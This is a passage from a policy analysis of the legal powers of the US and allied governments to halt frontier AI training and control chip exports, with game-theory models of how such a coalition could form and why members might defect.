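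A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Such suits are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a plaintiff must show that officials went beyond their powers or broke the Constitution. On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Commerce was therefore able to keep two models offline for 18 days on a doubtful legal theory, and it ended the order before a court would normally have ruled.

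In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, DW reports.

Washington made no exception for allies. When Downing Street asked for one, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had just negotiated access to Mythos 5. EU officials then had to discuss access with the White House instead of Anthropic, and French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch".

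IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks this interpretation is probably wrong. It sees the order as a safety intervention made with the only legal tool available, which happened to be aimed at foreigners. That seems to better explain the order's scope, since Americans lost access too. Whatever the motive, the order gave allied governments a reason to want their own frontier developers, and a government that has just begun paying for one will find a halt harder to accept.

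### The European Union and the Netherlands

In the EU, the Commission supervises AI models and national governments license exports. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, call for measures against a serious risk, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

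The EU AI Act mostly gives the Commission powers over what companies sell. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission could keep a finished model from European customers but has no clear power to stop its training. The Commission could cite Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. That might justify demanding safeguards during a training run, but it is a weak basis for forbidding all runs above a limit, and even weaker when a company plans to use the model only in-house.

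A faster route might be Article 122 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets a qualified majority of governments adopt emergency economic measures without a vote in the European Parliament. In 2022 they used it to agree to cut gas consumption, 16 days after the Commission proposed the cuts. But the article's wording concerns the economic situation and supply shortages, and nobody has tested whether it could support a ban on a technology for safety reasons. The treaties leave national security to each member state, so France could also act alone against Mistral, though it would probably need a new law.

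The EU can adopt common export control lists, but each of the 27 governments grants or refuses its own licences, as Mayer Brown explains. The Dutch based their 2023 rule on the public-security clause in Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which also allows national controls on human-rights grounds. The rule covers every destination outside the EU, so the Dutch government could refuse ASML a licence to ship to Taiwan or Arizona as well as to Shanghai. It could not so easily stop a sale to a chip factory in Ireland or Germany, because goods move freely inside the single market. Article 10 helps members coordinate by allowing one to require its own exporters to get a licence for an item that another has listed.

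Allied controls are weakest on servicing. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that allies control services only when weapons of mass destruction are involved. Dutch licences for parts and software therefore don't cover an engineer's visit itself.

The Dutch government does have a stronger law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952. In September 2025 it issued an order under the act that let it block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It suspended the order in November. Like the Defense Production Act, the law is meant to keep essential goods available, but a halt would require using it to withhold them.

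### The United Kingdom

British ministers can restrict exports, technology transfers and technical assistance by order under the Export Control Act 2002. The permitted grounds include harm to peace, security or stability in any region of the world. Britain added some advanced semiconductor technology to its own control list in 2024 without waiting for an international regime, so it could probably do the same for Arm's chip designs.

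The United Kingdom has no comparable power over training. The AI Security Institute began work without statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers prohibit activities by emergency regulation, but only if an event that threatens serious damage is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The Act could cover the first month of a halt after an alarming incident, but it would be hard to use for a halt meant to prevent one.

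Parliament can also legislate in a single day, as it did on 12 April 2025 when it passed an Act that let ministers direct how steel companies run their plants. A government with a Commons majority could do much the same for data centres, so Britain's lack of a standing power is less serious than it looks.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and give guidance but sets no penalties, so a domestic halt would need a new statute. Japan's export law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, is much stronger, and Japan has already used it against a friendly country. In July 2019, it began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, three days after announcing the change. According to CSIS, Japanese companies responded by moving production of those chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, where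 Japan's export rules did not apply. The United States could have controlled such overseas production under its foreign direct product rule, but no ally has a meaningful equivalent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The science minister can order a developer to stop breaching those duties, but training a large model is not a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Perez notes that another Korean law provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but that power applies to services people are already using.

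South Korea has broad export powers. Article 5 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict exports to protect human life, health and safety. South Korea has also used a separate law on industrial technology many times to block transfers of know-how to China, without having to show a military link.

Taiwan has similar powers. Its AI law mostly states principles, but Article 6 of its Foreign Trade Act allows it to suspend exports of particular goods for public safety or international cooperation. It can also act against named companies, as it did in June 2025 when it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. The two governments whose companies make the processors and most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can therefore restrict exports without describing their customers as military threats, which is probably the most useful legal fact in Asia for a coalition.

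| Jurisdiction | Stop training at home? | Stop exports, including to allies? | Speed of a relevant precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only by stretching the Defense Production Act, or by voluntary agreement | Yes, and servicing too | Same day (Anthropic, 2026) |
| United Kingdom | Briefly, in an emergency; otherwise needs a new Act | Yes, by ministerial order | One day (steel Act, 2025) |
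| European Union | Can restrict sale of a model, with no clear power over training | Sets common lists; members license | 16 days (gas cuts, 2022) |
| Netherlands | No specific power | Yes, outside the EU; servicing only through parts and software | Two months (tool list, 2023) |
| Japan | No; guidance only | Yes; companies can move production abroad | Three days (chemicals, 2019) |
| South Korea | Can enforce safety duties, not forbid training | Yes, on grounds that include human safety | None comparable |
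| Taiwan | No specific power | Yes, on grounds that include public safety | None comparable |

The last column shows how fast governments moved when they wanted to, usually with a law already in place. It gives little indication of how long they would take to decide.

### Does a safety ground fit?

Most export laws base restrictions on who will receive an item and what harm they might do with it. The argument for a halt, however, is that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous no matter who trains it, including a careful company in a friendly country. Commerce faced this mismatch in June 2026, when it used a rule about hostile intelligence services to cut off Canadians.

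One solution is to describe the danger as a weapons threat. In October 2022, US officials reasoned that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments don't read their own laws that way, but they might if the stated danger were AI that helps people build biological weapons or attack power grids. This argument is harder to make if the main fear is that developers will lose control of their own systems, because that danger doesn't involve a hostile user.

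European law may allow more than its wording suggests. In *Werner*, a 1995 case about a German export licence, the EU's Court of Justice held that a serious disturbance to foreign relations, or to the peaceful coexistence of nations, can affect a member state's security. A Dutch minister could argue that an uncontrolled race to build dangerous AI meets that test. The argument would probably succeed for sales to China, where the minister could also cite military grounds. For sales to Canada or Switzerland, the minister would have only the safety argument, which ASML or its customers would have good reason to challenge.

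The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) broadly forbids export bans, but two of its exceptions are relevant to a halt. Article XXI lets a country protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, such as trade that supplies a military establishment or an "emergency in international relations". The United States says each country decides for itself whether this exception applies, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel decided in 2019 that it could check whether an emergency existed. Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily.

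A coalition that stopped its own developers would have a better claim to the WTO's health exception than one that only withheld chips from others. China lost a WTO case over its rare-earth export limits in 2014, partly because it had not restricted domestic users even-handedly. Members of a halt would still have to explain why they could keep buying chips for existing models while outsiders could not. The legal risk is modest in practice, since the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019 and the US chip controls remain in place despite the complaint China filed in 2022. Trade law is more likely to affect how members word their rules than to prevent a halt.

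### A treaty, parallel rules or a declaration

No existing export-control body could implement a halt. According to CSIS, the Wassenaar Arrangement gives Russia a veto, usually considers new items only once a year, can take up to three years to list one, and is barred from directing its controls at any state. Taiwan is not a member. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that such bodies cannot keep up with AI and that the allies who control the supply chain need their own coalition.

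The governments could base the halt on a treaty, which would be the hardest form of agreement to abandon quietly and could set up inspectors and a common budget. But a treaty would be slow to approve. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, unless the president used an ordinary Act of Congress instead. If it touched powers that EU members have kept, all 27 might have to ratify it. The EU's trade agreement with Canada needs ratification by every member, so it has applied only provisionally since 2017. Governments could apply a halt treaty provisionally too, but they would still need domestic laws to bind their own developers, so a treaty alone would not fill the gaps in the table.

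Taiwan is a further difficulty because none of the other members recognises it as a state, but it has still been able to enter international agreements. It belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, and its representative office in Washington signed a trade agreement in 2023 with the American Institute in Taiwan, the body that handles US relations with the island. The closest model may be the convention on Pacific tuna fisheries, which lets Taiwan accept its obligations as a "fishing entity" alongside the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU. China belongs to that convention and tolerates the arrangement, but it would probably be less tolerant of a similar one designed to withhold chips from China.

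With parallel national rules, each government would adopt its own controls on an agreed date, as in the 2023 alignment. Taiwan could take part fully, since it would only be changing its own regulations, and no parliament would need to ratify anything. But the rules may not match, as the Dutch and Japanese lists did not match the American one, and any government could loosen its own rules without breaking a treaty.

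A political declaration could follow a single summit, but it would not by itself stop a shipment or a training run. It would be more useful if it set a common FLOP limit, a list of goods and a start date, and was paired with parallel rules. For a halt of a year or two, a declaration with parallel rules looks better than a treaty, which could take as long to negotiate and ratify as the halt itself would last. A ten-year halt would have to survive several changes of government in every member country. A treaty might then be worth the wait because it is harder to leave, with parallel rules in force until it was ready.

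## How a coalition could be designed to attract and keep members

Even with the legal power to halt, each of the seven governments would need a reason to use it. If a halt made the world safer, a country that stayed out would be safer too, and it could keep its developers working and its chips on sale. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s in environmental treaties, where a country that doesn't cut its pollution still benefits when others cut theirs.

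### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

No court can force a sovereign government to honour a treaty, so an agreement lasts only while its members prefer staying to leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. The argument uses two conditions for a stable coalition:

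- No member would do better by leaving while the others stay.
- No outsider would do better by joining.

The UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, works through a version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each country's payoff is

payoff = w × total pollution cut − (c ÷ 2) × (own cut)²

Every country gains from the total cut but pays only for its own, and each further unit it cuts costs more than the last. In the example, each country gains w = 10 from every unit cut by any country, and the cost of each further unit rises by c = 0.25. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so with three members each cuts 120.

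| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty of three countries is stable. A member has nothing to gain by leaving, because it would get 4,600 as an outsider to a treaty of two, the same as it gets as a member. A fourth country stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 6,200 to 5,600. The three members achieve about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With seven countries, the formula still gives a treaty of three, which would achieve about 24%.

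The number three comes from this particular formula. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simpler model, in which each country either cooperates or doesn't, and finds that the size of a stable treaty depends on the payoffs. Suppose cooperating costs a country 10, and each country that cooperates gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. Four members each get 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other three would get 9 − 10 = −1 by continuing to cooperate, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. Each member therefore stays. With five members, one would leave, because the other four would continue to cooperate and it would get 12 at no cost.

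A treaty can therefore hold only the smallest group for which cooperating is still worthwhile. If each country's cooperation were worth just 0.05 to the others, the treaty could hold 200 members, but they would gain almost nothing from it. Barrett concludes that worldwide cooperation can sustain itself only when the total gains are small.

These models treat countries as interchangeable, but chip suppliers are not. If a halt would collapse without South Korea's memory chips, South Korea cannot leave and still benefit from it, so it has a much stronger reason to stay than any of the ten countries in the FAO example. A coalition that holds several chokepoints as insurance against defection loses some of this advantage, because each member can then leave with less risk of ending the halt.

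Some economists think the theory is too pessimistic. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus about small coalitions came from particular numerical examples. Patient governments that deal with each other year after year might also sustain a large agreement by threatening to abandon it if anyone cheats. Barrett replies that the threat works only if the others would want to carry it out. If abandoning the agreement would hurt them more than overlooking one violation, a government considering cheating would expect them to renegotiate instead.

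That objection is especially strong for a halt. The obvious way to punish a member that resumes training is for the other members to resume too, but governments that had stopped because they thought training was dangerous would then be endangering themselves.

### Adding a penalty for staying out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed changing countries' incentives by forming a club whose benefits go only to members, so that countries lose something by staying out. Members would each keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins if it expects to be better off as a member.

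A small tariff made a large coalition with deep emissions cuts stable, whereas without a tariff the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. The tariff needed depends on how much the club requires of its members. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in almost every region, but at $100 a ton even a 10% tariff could not keep them all in.

The tariff is more credible than most penalties by Barrett's test, because a small tariff costs the countries that impose it little and can even benefit them. Critics object that a tariff on all of a country's goods, whatever their carbon content, would conflict with existing trade law, a point Nordhaus accepted. They add that the model leaves out retaliation, which could turn a small penalty into a trade war, and that the tariff would fall on poor countries that did little to cause climate change.

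A halt on frontier AI resembles the $100 case more than the $25 one, since it asks members to give up the leading edge of a very large industry. A small penalty would probably not hold them. The natural penalty for an AI coalition is refusing to sell chips to outsiders. Unlike a tariff, this costs the seller revenue and physically limits what outsiders can train, even if they still refuse to join. It puts less pressure on them to join as they learn to make their own chips.

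### The ozone treaty and CoCom

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty with a working penalty for staying out. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty took effect, and later stopped exporting to them. The ban also covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were complying anyway were exempt, so the treaty penalized conduct more than refusal to sign.

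Barrett contrasts Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which copied several of Montreal's features but had nothing to deter free riders. Trade restrictions were only part of the reason Montreal succeeded. Chemical companies also had substitutes within reach, so giving up the old products was fairly cheap. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' costs. Barrett thinks good negotiators could have repeated Montreal's success at Kyoto only if the underlying payoffs had been as favourable.

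For a halt, the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund would be compensation for suppliers that lose sales. There is no cheap substitute for frontier training, so an AI coalition would have to rely more on payments and penalties than the protocol did.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is closer in subject. The United States and its allies used it from 1950 to 1994 to keep military and advanced civilian technology, including semiconductors, from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. Allies took a similar approach in 2023, when they adopted parallel national rules.

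CoCom worked by unanimity, so any member could block an addition to the lists. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception, which any other member could veto. This kept governments in the group by letting them protect important sales, but it also let the least willing member limit how strict the lists were. The United States, usually the strictest member, was the heaviest user of exceptions in the 1970s. Unanimity also did not guarantee compliance. In 1957 Britain, without U.S. agreement, dropped the tighter controls that CoCom applied to China, and most other members followed.

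The penalties were also weak. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents waived the penalty for allies because, as the allies knew, the US needed them for other things.

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controllers. The export paperwork misdescribed the equipment as a simpler type that the rules allowed. CoCom had no inspectors, and it learned of the sale in 1985 from a former employee of the trading company involved. National governments imposed the penalties. Japan prosecuted the company and tightened its export law, and the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

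A cloud company could report a customer's training run as ordinary use of an existing model, and its government might be reluctant to check. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses this with inspectors and whistleblower rules. Parties would void any confidentiality contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours.

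### What members would get

To work as a club, a coalition must offer its members benefits that it can withhold from everyone else. Four candidates appear in the proposals or follow from them, and they differ a lot in strength.

Access to **chips** is the strongest benefit. The draft agreement would normally allow sales of AI chips between parties and bar sales to anyone else. Chips would still be useful during a halt for running existing models. The offer would appeal most to countries that buy chips, such as India and the Gulf states, and less to Taiwan and South Korea, which make them. Scher and colleagues would require case-by-case approval for sales of chipmaking machines, even to members, because a country could join, equip its factories and then leave.

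**Access to existing models** is also easy to withhold, as the US order against Anthropic showed in June 2026. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can keep using. The order left allies unsure whether the US would keep supplying them. A coalition could guarantee its members access that no single government could suspend, which Britain and the EU might value more than another discount on chips. MIRI, the research group behind the draft agreement, suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications and helping poorer countries with the costs.

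Safety research makes a poor membership benefit, because withholding it from outsiders would increase the danger the halt was meant to reduce. Members could reasonably keep back details of how to attack a model or evade its safeguards, but they should publish the rest.

**A vote on when to resume** would require no spending, and outsiders could not smuggle or copy it. It would matter most to smaller members, which might otherwise fear that Washington would restart training whenever it suited American companies. Neither major proposal offers smaller members a vote, even the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control the chipmaking steps that are hardest to replace. In the allied partnership that Belfield describes, the US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. In the draft agreement, the United States and China would start as the only members of the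 governing council, which could invite others to speak but not to vote.

### Which penalties are credible

Barrett's test is useful here: once a country has broken the rules, would the others want to carry out the punishment?

Refusing to sell chips to a country outside the coalition is a fairly good penalty, because limiting that country's computing power also serves the purpose of the halt. But the cost falls on a few suppliers, whose governments would ask for exceptions, as CoCom members did. Banning imports of outsiders' AI services is a better penalty. MIRI proposes such bans partly because outsiders that skip safety rules could undercut members' companies. Those companies would therefore lobby for the ban.

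Article XII of the draft agreement goes much further, allowing cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort against a country that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly makes deterrence clearer. Such threats would add little between allies, because the United States is not going to bomb a data centre in France and the French government would not believe a threat to do so.

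The United States would be the hardest member to keep, because allies could cut off its supplies only at great cost to their own companies. Belfield describes a technical alternative called multiparty control, in which chips start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. If allies held some of the keys, an American administration could not resume training alone, at least on those chips. But today's chips lack this feature. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that secure versions of such on-chip controls are two to five years away, and that weaker ones are possible within months. Allies would therefore have to trust Washington through the first years of a halt, or keep enough control over supplies of new chips to make breaking the halt expensive.

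### How the existing proposals compare

Belfield proposes three international arrangements. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models jointly. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's standards. Of the four, only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop frontier training.

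| | Allied partnership | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The US, democratic allies and leading companies | Probably US allies without China | Any country that meets the agency's standards | All countries, led by the US and China |
| **Trigger** | A successful pilot project leads to larger ones | Grows out of existing AI safety institutes | A country fails to meet the standards | Entry into force, before anyone trains a dangerous model |
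| **Limit on training** | None; it would carry out the largest runs itself | Safety checks on the largest runs, starting at around 10^26 FLOP | None directly | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 |
| **Penalty** | Outsiders come last in the queue for new chips, or get none | None of its own | No advanced chips until the country complies | No chips, then sanctions, sabotage or force |
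| **Exit** | Allies can withdraw | Not specified | Not specified | 12 months' notice; surrender or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking tools |

The draft would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model made before the agreement, so that developers could not get round the main limit by improving old models bit by bit. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site for each run between 10^22 FLOP and the limits, and approve it in writing. An allied coalition that adopted these rules without China would need to decide whose inspectors replaced the Chinese ones. Letting a Dutch or Korean inspector refuse an American training run would be one way to give smaller members real influence.

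Unlike the draft agreement, Belfield's proposal starts from what allies already do, testing models and controlling chip exports, and adds obligations over years or decades. That makes joining easier, but the partnership would push the frontier forward in the meantime. Belfield gives examples of training runs reaching 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 100,000 times the draft agreement's limit. The partnership could still make a later halt simpler. If members sold the newest chips only to the partnership, as Belfield suggests they eventually might, frontier training would move into one jointly run project that governments could stop. But they would also have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, which would make stopping politically harder.

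Scher and colleagues start from the limit they think safety requires and work back to the powers needed to enforce it. Their proposal is much closer to a halt, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Their appendix describes a gradual route that begins with declarations and information sharing.

The two proposals also set opposite exit terms. An ally could leave Belfield's partnership freely, which makes it attractive to join but easy to abandon. A country leaving the draft agreement would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. That would be a serious but bearable condition for a country with a few data centres, whereas Taiwan would have to disable the factories its economy depends on. A clause that severe might keep Taiwan from joining, and few people would expect the other members to enforce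 it. A long notice period during which supply denial continued looks more realistic for an allied coalition. It could be combined with multiparty control of new chips once the technology was ready.

### A minimum-participation clause based on chokepoints

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have joined, so each government knows it won't be halting alone. It can also make every required member pivotal, like the four countries in Barrett's second model, because the halt doesn't start unless they all join.

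For a halt, the clause should require members to be able to withhold a set share of the AI chips that outsiders want. The simplest clause would require a set number of members, such as six of the seven jurisdictions, but that would be a mistake because the jurisdictions control such different things.

The estimates of China's computing power give a rough figure for that share. To reach a limit of 2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, outsiders would need about 5.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). China probably has 3 million and, without foreign memory, could add another million in two years. That leaves room for 1.8 million more before the halt stops binding. If the world's factories can make 22 million a year, roughly Nvidia's output in 2026, then

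required share = 1 − 1.8 ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 96%

For a five-year halt, the same calculation gives 99.7%. These figures don't account for smuggling or improvements in algorithms, so the true requirement is probably higher.

The table shows the results of leaving one jurisdiction out of the coalition at a time. It counts only the chips that outsiders could complete with the memory and other parts available to them.

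| Missing member | What outsiders gain | Two-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most frontier developers, and 18% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Fails | Fails |
| South Korea | About 83% of HBM, and some advanced processors | Fails | Fails |
| Taiwan | Most advanced processors and packaging, but almost no HBM | Holds, on memory alone | Fails if Chinese memory makers catch up |
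| Netherlands | New lithography machines and servicing | Holds | Probably fails |
| Japan | Photoresist, coating tools and possibly Nikon's lithography machines | Holds | Doubtful |
| Other EU members | German mirrors and lasers, and Mistral | Holds | Holds if ASML cannot sell |
| United Kingdom | Arm's chip designs | Holds | Holds |

Every row meets the six-of-seven rule, but the two-year halt fails in two rows and the ten-year halt fails in at least three. South Korea's result is the most surprising, because Taiwan usually gets more attention. South Korea could supply the memory China lacks, and Samsung also makes advanced processors. If South Korea has the 8% of leading-edge production that is outside Taiwan, and AI chips follow the same split, it could sell outsiders 3.5 million H100e over two years, about twice what the limit leaves room for. Korean memory for Chinese processors would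 add to that supply.

If Taiwan stayed out, each Chinese memory stack could feed a faster, Taiwanese-made processor, so the halt would have less margin than the table suggests.

A clause for a short halt could require members to host nearly all the developers able to train above the limit and to control at least 96% of the AI chips outsiders could otherwise obtain. In practice, the United States and South Korea would both have to join. A clause for a ten-year halt would add a condition on chipmaking tools, which would require the Netherlands and probably Japan to join. Taiwan's membership would also become necessary. Officials would need to recalculate the shares each year because Chinese production could make a chokepoint ineffective even if membership stayed the same.

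Past treaties show the danger of requiring particular members. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect within 16 months. Kyoto needed 55 countries, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach that figure without Russia, which did not ratify until 2004, after winning European support for joining the World Trade Organization. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify, and it still isn't in force.

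South Korea could bargain in the same way. To reduce this leverage, a coalition could tie the FLOP limit to the share of supply it controls, so that a missing member would weaken the halt but couldn't block it. If South Korea stayed out and sold outsiders only the 3.5 million H100e, the other members could still keep outsiders below about 2.6×10^28 FLOP for two years. That limit would be higher if Chinese processors used Korean memory.

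Waiting for the last signature would also give outsiders time to stockpile, as Chinese buyers did in 2023. Members could avoid this by restricting exports as soon as they sign and starting the domestic halt once all the required members have signed. But then ASML and SK Hynix would lose sales while American developers continued to train, and the United States would have less reason to hurry. Suppliers would have some protection if the export restrictions lapsed unless the domestic halt began by a fixed deadline.

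## Why a member might refuse or defect

Participation rules and penalties work only if they answer the objection a government actually has. A holdout, meaning a jurisdiction whose refusal or defection weakens or defeats the halt, could have any of four motives:

- A free rider accepts that the danger is real but would rather let others pay for stopping it.
- A sole supplier is willing to join but knows the halt needs it, so it asks for more.
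- A doubting government thinks the danger is small and sees mostly costs.
- A government that fears retaliation would join if China could not punish it for doing so.

A government can have several of these motives at once, and they are hard to tell apart in negotiations. For example, a supplier that wants more money has good reason to say it doubts the danger.

### When a government's choice depends on the others

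Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to halt or carry on. Carrying on means training for a country with AI developers, and selling for a supplier. A country that carries on earns 3 but does 2 of harm to itself and 2 to the other country. The table lists A's result first.

| | B halts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A carries on** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

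Suppose two members, A and B, each choose whether to halt or carry on. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it carries on. The same is true for B, so both carry on and end up with −1, when they could have had 0 by halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member has a reason to free ride on the other's halt. Promising to halt doesn't help, because A would still do better by breaking its promise. Only a penalty for carrying on or a payment for halting, worth more than 1, would change A's choice.

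Now suppose both governments fear greater harm. They expect each country to suffer 4 units of harm if one of them carries on, and only 1 more if both do, because one disaster would leave less for another to destroy.

| | B halts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A carries on** | −1, −4 | −2, −2 |

This is an assurance game. A wants to halt if B does, but if B carries on, A might as well carry on too and earn the revenue. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on whether each member trusts the other to halt. With these payoffs, A should halt only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections and a minimum-participation clause help by raising that confidence, even if they carry no penalty.

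The same treaty could be an assurance game for a member that thinks carrying on alone would bring its own country more danger than gain, and a prisoner's dilemma for a member that doesn't. If member A thinks this and member B doesn't, A will expect B to carry on, and will carry on as well.

A government that doubts the danger, and puts the harm from both countries carrying on at less than 3, is in neither game. It prefers both carrying on to a joint halt, and will join only if it receives a payment or new evidence changes its mind.

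A fairly modest threat of Chinese retaliation can break up a coalition whose members all want the halt. In the assurance game, a penalty that lowers A's payoff from halting by 0.5 raises the confidence A needs that B will halt too, from two-thirds to five-sixths. If the penalty exceeds 1, A will carry on even if it is certain that B will halt.

### What an indispensable supplier can ask for

Sole suppliers bargain over how to divide the gains. Game theorists often use the Shapley value to work out what share each party's contribution would justify. They take every order in which the members could join one at a time, and in each order they give all the credit to the member whose arrival turns the group into a working coalition. A member's Shapley value is its average credit across all the orders.

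An illustrative halt needs the United States for its developers, the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for processors, and either Japan for photoresist or South Korea for memory. The five members can join in 120 orders. Japan completes the coalition in only six of them, when it joins fourth and South Korea joins last. Its value, the share of orders in which it completes the coalition, is therefore 6 ÷ 120 = 0.05. South Korea's is the same, and the other three members have 0.30 each.

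To turn these shares into side payments, suppose the halt is worth $100 billion a year to the five members together, after costs. Each member's payment is its Shapley share of that amount minus its net gain or loss without payments. The figures in the third column are invented.

| Member | Shapley value | Result before payments | Side payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.30 | +$100 billion | Pays $70 billion |
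| Netherlands | 0.30 | −$5 billion | Receives $35 billion |
| Taiwan | 0.30 | −$20 billion | Receives $50 billion |
| Japan | 0.05 | +$30 billion | Pays $25 billion |
| South Korea | 0.05 | −$5 billion | Receives $10 billion |

The Netherlands loses only $5 billion but can ask for seven times that, so suppliers might still refuse to join a coalition that offered just enough to cover their losses. Japan and South Korea could instead get less than the Shapley value gives them. If the other members make the two compete, either can undercut the other until its price only just covers its costs.

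That result depends on Japan and South Korea supplying different inputs. If both made the same input, outsiders could buy it from whichever country stayed out, so the coalition would need both, and each of the five members would have a value of 0.20. Even if their inputs differ, the two could bargain as a bloc. The bloc would be as indispensable as each of the other three members and could claim 0.25, instead of the 0.10 the two have between them separately.

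The length of the halt also affects which members are indispensable. On the estimates used for the participation clause, a two-year halt could work without the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan but not without the United States or South Korea, which would each have a share of 0.50. A ten-year halt probably needs all five, with a share of 0.20 each. If the members agreed to two years and later wanted to extend, the compensation the Netherlands could demand would rise from almost nothing just when the others needed its help. They would do better to settle Dutch compensation for a long halt at the start.

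The method also makes less plausible assumptions. It treats every order of joining as equally likely, though the United States would almost certainly move early. It assumes that a partial halt is worth nothing, and that governments can put a price on safety and pay each other in cash. It predicts a reasonable division of the gains, but not whether the parties will agree to one. If the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan each insisted on 40%, there would be no halt, even though all three would have gained from one.

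### What members sell to China, and to each other

China still buys a lot from the companies that a halt would restrict. ASML (2026) told investors in July that it expected China to account for around 20% of its sales this year, which would be about €9 billion. China's share of ASML's machine sales had fallen from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the next, according to the Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026).

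SK Hynix sells more to China in a quarter than ASML does in a year. In the second quarter of 2026, China accounted for $12.9 billion, or 24.8%, of SK Hynix's $52.1 billion revenue, according to SEC-API.io's *SK hynix* (2026), a summary of the company's filings. Most of these sales must be ordinary memory for phones, computers and servers, because US rules already keep high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from China, so a halt could allow them to continue.

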